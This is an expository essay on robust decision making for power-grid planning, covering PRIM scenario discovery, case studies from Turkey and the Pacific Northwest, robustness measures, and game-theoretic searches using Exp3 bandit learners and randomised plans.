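Planners use scenario discovery to find a short description of the conditions in which a plan gives unacceptable results. The most common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presented free software for using PRIM this way, so that planners could find those conditions and hedge against them.

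PRIM describes failures with a box, meaning a set of upper or lower limits on one or more conditions. Analysts judge a box by two scores:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

The search works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each condition, try cutting off a thin slice at the top or bottom of its range, typically 5% of the runs still in the box.
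3. Make the cut that leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat until the box is too small to be useful, recording both scores at each step.

In the example, some of the boxes along the way might be:

| Limits of the box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Demand growth above 1% | 750 | 195 | 98% | 26% |
| Demand growth above 2% | 500 | 180 | 90% | 36% |
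| Demand growth above 2%, gas above $8 | 250 | 160 | 80% | 64% |
| Demand growth above 3%, gas above $8 | 125 | 100 | 50% | 80% |

The fourth box contains 160 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 80%. It has 250 runs in all, so its density is 64%. Outside it, Medium fails in 40 of 750 runs, or about 5%. Runs in the last box fail more often, but that box misses half the failures. The analyst, rather than the algorithm, chooses which box to use, usually preferring one with few limits because a box with six is hard to explain.

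Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out that PRIM can miss the best box. It increases density step by step, so it can get stuck at a box that no single cut improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Forward selection has a similar flaw. Boxes also describe some failures badly. If a plan fails whenever coal is expensive relative to gas, the failures lie on one side of a diagonal line, and no box with separate limits on the two prices fits them well. To describe these failures with a box, the analyst has to think of using the ratio of the prices as a variable.

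### Revising the plan

The company can now name the scenario, a boom with expensive gas, and ask whether it could happen and whether another plan would perform better. Suppose it runs the staged line through the same 1,000 futures and the line fails in only 60, mostly those where permits for the second circuit take more than four years. The company could change the plan to apply for both sets of permits at the start, then test it again. It stops when the remaining failures seem too unlikely to matter or too expensive to prevent.

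The company has to consider likelihood again at this stage, but the question is now easier to discuss. If low demand is ruled out, Staged costs less on average than Medium when the probability of high demand is above one third, so the company only has to decide whether it is. Robust Bayesian analysis leads to the same kind of threshold, but it starts from scenarios somebody has already written, whereas here the search produced the scenario.

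### A Turkish power station in 500 futures

In 2006 the World Bank approved a project to rehabilitate an old power station at Afsin Elbistan in Turkey, which burned local lignite, a low-grade coal. The appraisal estimated that electricity from the rehabilitated station would cost 3.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.41 cents from a new gas-fired station, and that the project's rate of return would be 25%. The return stayed at 14% or more in every sensitivity test, above the bank's usual minimum of 12%. The appraisal concluded that rehabilitation would be cheapest "under any scenario".

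Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014), in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, rebuilt the economic model and ran five options, including the new gas station, through 500 futures. They varied seven conditions, mostly over much wider ranges than the appraisal had used. Rehabilitation was the cheapest option in only 269 of the 500. They then used PRIM to describe the failures:

| Failure | Futures | Conditions found | Coverage | Density |
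|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation costs more than new gas station | 153 | A ton of lignite costs over 4.5% as much as 1,000 cubic metres of gas | 60% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation returns under 12% | 99 | Electricity below 5.9 cents, lignite above $6.30 a ton | 74% | 79% |
| New gas station returns under 12% | 128 | Electricity below 7.3 cents, gas above $220 per 1,000 cubic metres | 78% | 80% |

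Construction time, capital cost and the discount rate, which ranged from 1% to 20% across the scenarios, mattered less than these prices, so officials could have stopped arguing about those three factors. The price of lignite deserved more attention. In 2004, when the local mine was producing far below capacity, lignite cost $11.46 a ton. That was 5.2% of a gas price of $220, above the danger line. But most of the mine's costs were fixed, so running it at about two-thirds of capacity would have kept the price below $6.

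Bonzanigo and Kalra agreed with the original appraisal that rehabilitation was a sound choice, but their analysis added a reason to watch the mine. It left 61 of the 153 futures in the first row unexplained, and they suggest that further searches would find more conditions.

They chose this case because it had good data, but the appraisal's narrow tests were typical. Of the ten appraisals they reviewed for World Bank energy and transport projects, nine tested how changes in investment costs, often of only 20% up or down, would affect the preferred option. All ten listed delay as a key risk, but only two included it in the economic analysis.

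### The Pacific Northwest's 800 futures

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council plans electricity for Oregon, Washington, Idaho and Montana. Congress authorized it in 1980 after demand forecasts had led the region to start too many power stations. Washington's public utilities planned five nuclear plants, finished one and defaulted on their bonds. The council has planned for a range of possible demand ever since.

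The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Seventh Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* (2016) tested strategies in 800 futures under more than 20 sets of assumptions about policy and resources. In over 90% of the futures, the cheapest strategy met all growth in demand until 2030 through more efficient use of electricity. New gas-fired stations were seldom needed before 2021. Unlike Lempert and colleagues, the council drew its futures from assumed probability distributions and treated some of the resulting shares of futures as probabilities.

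The council's *Appendix L* describes how it drew the futures for demand. In simplified form,

demand in year t = reference forecast × exp(aθ₁ + bθ₂t + cθ₃t²)

where each θ is a random draw from a bell curve, made once for each future. The council chose a, b and c so that the spread matched the gap between its own high, medium and low forecasts. The 800 demand paths therefore contain little more information about the width of the range than those three forecasts did, although a bell curve allows some paths to go beyond them.

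The forecasts ranged from 0.4% to 0.95% growth a year before new efficiency measures, or 8% to 21% over twenty years. By September 2026 the council expected growth of 50% to 100% over the next two decades, or 2.0% to 3.5% a year, largely because of data centres, according to KXLY's *Northwest power demand expected to surge 50-100% over next two decades* (2026). The new forecast could also be wrong, but its lower end is more than double the upper end of the old range.

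The 2016 plan holds up better than its forecasts. Energy efficiency was cheap and worth buying in almost any future, and the plan warned that the region would need more gas-fired stations if demand grew rapidly for a long time. That warning would have prepared planners better than the 90% figure.

### The latest plan: from 13,500 futures to ten

The council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026) combines five paths for demand, three for gas prices, ten patterns of gas-price spikes and 90 sets of river, wind and solar conditions, giving 13,500 futures. Optimising over all of them was impractical, so planners selected ten for each of seven sample years. They ranked the futures by net load, which is demand minus the output of existing renewable plants, including hydroelectric ones, and took one from each tenth of the ranking.

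Most of the 13,500 futures therefore did not directly affect the choice of investments. If one future were picked at random from each tenth, a year's ten futures would have only a 10% chance of including one from the worst 1% by net load.

According to the council's *Technical Appendix K*, the planning model searched for the lowest expected cost over the ten futures and stopped once it was within 3% of the optimum. Planners repeated the search for 13 sensitivity cases. The council's *Technical Appendix N* describes the harshest, in which emerging technologies arrive ten years late, nobody builds transmission beyond what is already under construction, and the region can add at most 12,100 megawatts of new generation by 2032 instead of 23,000.

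The council then based a single strategy on what these results had in common. For 2027 to 2032 it recommends 9,000 megawatts of renewables, 5,200 of storage and 2,100 of gas-fired plant. It also wants efficiency measures that save an average of 1,060 megawatts over the year, and 590 megawatts of demand that customers can reduce at peak times.

The next step is the closest to robust decision making. The council runs the candidate strategy through a second model, which simulates the power system hour by hour under all 90 sets of weather conditions, to measure how often, how long and how severely power runs short. If the strategy fails, planners change it and test it again. The test covers shortages thoroughly, but it doesn't cover futures in which the region has built far too much, the mistake that led to the council's creation. The council took comments on the draft until 16 October 2026 and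 aimed to adopt the final plan in November.

### When the measure decides the winner

"Robust" has no single definition, and planners who use different measures can rank the same plans differently. In the invented example, let each level of demand stand for a third of the futures:

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large | Staged | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cost ($ billion) | 30 | 21 | 18 | 19 | Large |
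| Largest regret ($ billion) | 12 | 3 | 7 | 1 | Staged |
| Share of futures costing $14 billion or less | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Medium |
| Share of futures costing $18 billion or less | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | Large |

Raising the limit from $14 billion to $18 billion moves Large from last place to first. Staged misses the higher limit only when demand is high, and then by only $1 billion, but a pass-or-fail test treats that the same as Small's $12 billion miss. Planners who use a threshold should therefore also report how badly each plan fails.

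Cameron McPhail and colleagues (2018) traced disagreements between robustness measures to three choices: whether to use costs or regrets, which futures to count, and how to combine the results. A further paper in 2020 examined the selection of futures more closely. In the invented example, that selection can change which plan looks more robust. Suppose a plan passes if it costs within $2 billion of the cheapest plan in that future. If 300 of 1,000 futures have high demand, Medium passes in 700 and Large in 300. If someone raises the upper limit on demand growth so that 600 have high demand, Medium passes in 400 and Large in 600. Staged passes in all 1,000 either way, so a planner who has found a good hedging plan can worry less about which futures are in the sample.

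### Ranges, surprises and explanations

People still choose the ranges, and even a wide range is a judgement. In the Turkish study, gas prices ran from $110 to $440 per 1,000 cubic metres, although the price had stayed above $220 since 2006. If the range had started at $220, lignite would have passed the 4.5% danger line in about 12 of the 500 futures, by a calculation from the study's own ranges, compared with the 97 that Bonzanigo and Kalra found. The danger line would hardly move, because it depends on the cost of running the two stations. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the conditions for failure than to the number of failures.

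Sampling each condition independently also creates futures that make little sense, such as an economic slump with soaring demand for electricity. Some of the failures may come from these futures, which the analyst has to remove afterwards. Cross-impact balances would have excluded them at the start.

A legal dispute that the model left out stopped the Turkish project from going ahead. It was between the government and a private company that had signed an agreement in 1999 to operate the station. The 500 futures varied construction time from two to six years, but the project was completed in all of them. The problem was foreseeable, since the case was already in progress when the World Bank designed the project, and the appraisal rated the risk of delay as moderate. A planner who had written four scenarios by hand and talked to a lawyer might well have included the dispute.

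Computing time also limits how many scenarios planners can test. The Turkish model began as a spreadsheet and was easy to run 2,500 times. One run of AEMO's model can take days, and even at a day each, 1,000 runs would take a single machine almost three years. Planners who want to test thousands of futures usually have to use a simpler model, which may lose the detail that distinguishes one transmission line from another.

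Bonzanigo and Kalra admit that the method has a steep learning curve, from setting up the problem to explaining the results, though they expect time and training to overcome this. A minister can quickly grasp a description such as "a boom with expensive gas", but it is harder to explain why that description misses a fifth of the failures, or why failure in 200 out of 1,000 futures does not mean a 20% risk.

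### Whether British grid planning needs it

Dent and colleagues, the Edinburgh statisticians who advised NESO, thought its decisions were too well structured to need this approach, which usually depends on working with decision-makers over long periods. In their view, planners understand the possible futures of the British grid well enough, and the possible decisions are few and clearly defined.

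The claim about the decisions is well supported, since engineers can list the reinforcements that might relieve a congested part of the network. The claim about the futures is weaker, because the British scenario exercises published before the electricity industry was privatised did not foresee privatisation. A problem can also look well structured because planners have already reduced it to four scenarios.

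National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, was less confident about its own methods. *Probabilistic Pathways for Energy System Planning*, its description of a research project, says that the operator's scenario work put few numbers on uncertainty. The operator analysed only the most demanding pathway in detail when it worked out what the network would need, because the calculations took so long. The project proposed using fast approximate models to analyse many more pathways. This only partly supports robust decision making, since the operator wanted to attach probabilities to the pathways, as the Edinburgh team would.

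NESO could combine the two approaches. It could use a fast model to run its shortlisted network designs through a few thousand futures, look for conditions in which the preferred design performs worse than another, and check those conditions with the full model. If the full model gave the same result, the conditions would be strong candidates for the sensitivities that NESO has to agree with Ofgem. NESO could then use the Edinburgh team's method to work out how probable those conditions would have to be to change the decision.

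## Searching a very large matrix as a game against nature

Robust decision making starts from a plan that somebody already favours, but a planner with tens of thousands of possible plans and thousands of scenarios has no obvious place to start. Liu and Teytaud proposed having an algorithm search the outcome matrix and show people only the few plans and scenarios worth arguing about.

The test problem had 59,049 plans and 19,683 scenarios, the numbers that ten investment choices and nine uncertain conditions would produce if each had three levels. The matrix therefore had about 1.16 billion cells. If each cell took an hour to calculate, one machine would need about 133,000 years to fill the matrix, and 10,000 machines would need about 13 years. Wald's and Savage's rules both require the whole matrix, because the largest cost or regret in a row could be in any of its cells.

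### Nature as a player

Liu and Teytaud treat planning as a game. The planner picks a row to minimize the cost in the resulting cell, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks a column to maximize it. Either player can use a mixed strategy, which means assigning each option a probability and choosing at random with those probabilities.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on average by changing their own strategy alone. If x stands for the planner's probabilities, y for nature's and C(x, y) for the average cost, the pair x*, y* is an equilibrium when

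C(x*, y) ≤ C(x*, y*) ≤ C(x, y*) for every x and y

A game can have several equilibria, but in a game like this one they all have the same average cost.

Wald's rule works as if nature saw the planner's choice and then picked the worst scenario for it. Liu and Teytaud object that nature doesn't take our decisions into account. Gas prices, for example, don't depend on which line a company builds. In their game, nature chooses without seeing the plan, and the case for the method rests on that difference.

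This removes less pessimism than it seems to, because nature still chooses its probabilities to do the planner as much harm as possible, even though it can't see the plan. By a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928, the planner's equilibrium strategy is also the mix of plans with the lowest worst-case average cost, so the method is Wald's rule for a planner who can choose among plans at random.

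Anderson and Zachary point out that some decisions are self-reinforcing, because they make the outcome that justifies them more likely. For example, a large transmission line to a windy region may attract the wind farms that justify building it. Neither the game nor an ordinary outcome matrix allows for this, because both treat the scenarios as fixed.

### The three lines as a game

In the invented example, the game on costs has a simple solution in which the company builds Large and nature chooses high demand, at a cost of 18. Switching to Medium would raise the cost to 21, and switching to Small would raise it to 30. Any other level of demand would lower it. Wald's rule also selects Large, and adding the staged line doesn't change this, because Staged costs 19 under high demand.

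The game on regrets has no such solution. If the company always builds Medium, nature chooses high demand, and the company would then prefer Large. If it always builds Large, nature chooses low demand, and the company would prefer a smaller line. The equilibrium mixes Medium (probability 7/8) with Large (1/8), while nature mixes low demand (3/8) with high demand (5/8). The company's expected regret is then the same under both levels of demand:

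- low demand: 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 7 = 2.625
- high demand: 7/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 0 = 2.625

Central demand would give only 0.375, so nature never chooses it. Small would have an expected regret of 7.5 against nature's mix, so the company never builds it. The matrix shrinks to two rows and two columns:

| Regret | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Large | 7 | 0 |

Liu and Teytaud hope to do this on a much larger scale. People could discuss these four cells in a meeting, and the cells contain the main disagreement, whether to risk overbuilding. Liu and Teytaud, however, use rewards rather than regrets, so their version corresponds to the game on costs. It has the same weakness as Wald's rule, in that a scenario can dominate the choice because it is expensive whatever the company builds.

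### Two learners

To find the equilibrium without filling in the matrix, Liu and Teytaud have two copies of a learning program play each other, one for the planner and one for nature. The program, Exp3, comes from research on gamblers who face a row of slot machines and have to learn which pays best. Auger, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Games*, set out the steps:

1. Each learner starts with a score of zero for every option.
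2. The planner's learner draws a plan at random and nature's draws a scenario. Options with higher scores have higher probabilities.
3. The model calculates that one cell. The planner's reward r lies between 0 and 1, and nature's is 1 − r.
4. Each learner divides its reward by the probability it had given the option, and adds the result to that option's score.
5. The learners repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.

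The probability of drawing option i is

p(i) = α/K + (1 − α) × exp(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ)

where K is the number of options, Sᵢ is the score of option i, α is the share of draws that ignore the scores, and η sets how strongly the learner favours high scores. The division in step 4 makes up for rare draws. An option with a probability of 1% that earns 0.5 adds 50 to its score, so a good plan can catch up even if the learner seldom tries it.

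The learners' probabilities may not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) found that two copies of Exp3 kept oscillating around the equilibrium. But the share of rounds in which each learner picks each option over the whole run does converge to an equilibrium, according to *Multiple Tree for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2011). The planner should therefore use these shares rather than the final probabilities.

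After millions of rounds the learners will have tried a great many options, most of them rarely, so the list needs pruning. Auger and colleagues drop every option whose share of the rounds, xᵢ, is below

ζ = maxⱼ (T xⱼ)^0.7 / T

then scale up the remaining shares to total 100%. The most frequent option always survives. A higher exponent prunes more. If T is 12 million and the favourite plan has a share of 7/8, an exponent of 0.7 removes plans with less than about 0.7% of the rounds, and an exponent of 0.9 removes those with less than about 17%. In the regret game, the second setting would delete Large, with its share of 12.5%, and simply recommend Medium.

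Dropping the small shares can make a mix worse. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) shows that simple ways of shortening a mix can give poor results. In some games the best mix of two options and the best mix of three have no option in common, so a planner can't reliably find the best short list by trimming a longer one.

### How much calculation the game saves

For a square matrix with K rows and K columns, algorithms like Exp3 need a number of samples proportional to

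K log K / ε²

where ε is the permitted error as a share of the range of rewards. With 59,049 rows, K log K is only about 650,000, which is why the method looks so cheap.

However, the number of samples needed depends heavily on the precision required. Leaving out constant factors, an error of 10% of the range needs 65 million samples, and an error of 1% needs 6.5 billion, which is more than the number of cells in Liu and Teytaud's matrix. Costs in the example of the three lines range from $10 billion to $30 billion, so a 10% error is $2 billion, more than the difference in average cost between Medium and Large. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an actual run may do much better.

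Auger and colleagues proved that pruning can remove the dependence on ε if the equilibrium is unique and involves at most k options on each side. The number of samples is then proportional to K log K × k³ᵏ. The last factor is 64 for k = 2 but 19,683 for k = 3, where the guaranteed number of samples is again larger than the number needed to fill in the whole matrix. The proof also assumes that every cell is 0 or 1 (it can be adapted to other fractions) and that the planner solves the small remaining game exactly. In their experiments on choosing decks for a Pokémon card game, the pruned version beat plain Exp3 at every setting they tried, even though they skipped the exact solution.

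Later theory is more encouraging. Ratliff (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, gives a method that needs about n × k⁵ cells of an n-by-n matrix, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of plans in the equilibrium. That is about 243n cells when k is 3. But for any algorithm, some matrices require a number of cells proportional to n², and a planner can't know beforehand whether k will be small enough for the method to save much.

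### What the test found

With their largest budget, Liu and Teytaud sampled about 12 million of the 1.16 billion cells, or roughly 1%. When they set the exponent to 0.9, an average of 1.17 plans remained. At least one plan always remains, so at least 83% of the runs must have ended with a single plan.

They then modified the problem and allowed up to 1,000 samples for each of the 59,049 plans, or up to about 59 million in all. Many runs still left too many plans for anyone to read. Near-duplicate plans are one possible cause. If the regret game contained ten almost identical versions of Medium, they might share its probability of 7/8 and get less than 9% each. Large would then be at the top of the list with 12.5%, although the company should almost certainly build some version of the medium line.

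Liu and Teytaud counted only the surviving plans. The method is also meant to produce a short list of critical scenarios, and their counts don't show whether it did.

They also describe the model as a toy. It had to be quick enough to run millions of times, and a real planning model is too slow for that. At one hour per cell, 12 million samples would take 10,000 machines about 50 days. At one second per cell, a single machine could finish in about 139 days, but only with a much simpler model.

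### Rolling dice for a transmission line

A company building eight similar lines could follow the regret equilibrium by making seven medium and one large. A company building only one line would have to choose its size at random, with a seven-in-eight chance of medium and a one-in-eight chance of large. Delage and Saif (2018), in *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, concede that this is "unconventional, and somehow counterintuitive".

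There is a mathematical case for the die. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that the largest expected regret is never higher with randomisation than without it, provided the opponent knows the probabilities but not the result of the roll. In the example it falls from 3 to 2.625. With only two plans, either of which could turn out better, minimax regret always randomises, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). The smallest achievable regret is then

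M₁M₂ / (M₁ + M₂)

where M₁ is the most that plan 1 could save compared with plan 2, and M₂ is the most that plan 2 could save compared with plan 1. If Medium and Large were the only lines available, these would be 5 and 3, giving a regret of 1.875. The company would build Large with a probability of 3/8. Removing Small, which the company was never going to build, has tripled the chance of a large line. Randomising therefore doesn't cure minimax regret of its dependence on irrelevant plans.

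The gain also disappears once the die is rolled. The company then owns either a medium line, with a largest regret of 3, or a large one, with a largest regret of 7. If the roll came up Large and demand stayed low, the company would struggle to explain the extra $7 billion to its customers. Politicians who rely on a fixed procedure to avoid accusations of favouritism would probably not welcome a lottery either.

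The mix is more useful as a hint that the list of plans is incomplete. *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* finds that randomising can't help when the probabilities are known and both the set of possible plans and the measure of risk are convex, which roughly means that the planner can blend any two plans and that blending never increases the risk. In the three-line example, the probabilities are unknown and the company can't build seven-eighths of one line and an eighth of another, so randomising has some value. A plan that hedges provides the same benefit without randomising. Once Staged is available, with a regret of 1 in every scenario, the equilibrium is to build it every time. Nature then has many equally good mixes, including one that gives every scenario the same probability, so the algorithm could no longer identify the critical scenarios.

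### Later work

*Efficient Decision Making under Uncertainty in a Power System Investment Problem* (2019), a peer-reviewed version of Liu and Teytaud's paper, again tested the method on an artificial problem. It was partly funded by POST, a project that the French environment agency ADEME financed to improve models of very large grids. ADEME's *POST* (2014) describes work on optimising power stations and transmission together, with a case study of several European countries. Some of that work was used in real planning. Artelys' *ADEME presentation of a study on the evolution of the electricity mix* covers a study of European electricity from 2020 to 2060, and credits POST with the decomposition techniques used to break up the study's optimisation, which has 520 million variables. These techniques help planners solve one very large problem but do not involve games, and no grid operator appears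 to have adopted the game itself.

Researchers have continued to study randomised decisions, mostly in other fields. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) lists applications to choosing which products a shop offers and to disrupting an opponent's network. Several of the studies it cites use column generation, which starts with a few options and adds new ones only when they improve the answer. Column generation would suit grid planning better than drawing plans at random, because planners already have models that search for good plans. For example, if a company knew only of Small, Medium and Large, it could run a stochastic optimisation with nature's mix of 3/8 low and 5/8 high demand as the probabilities. Medium and Large would each cost 17.6 on average. If the model could also choose taller towers and a wider strip of land, it would find Staged, which would cost 16 on average.
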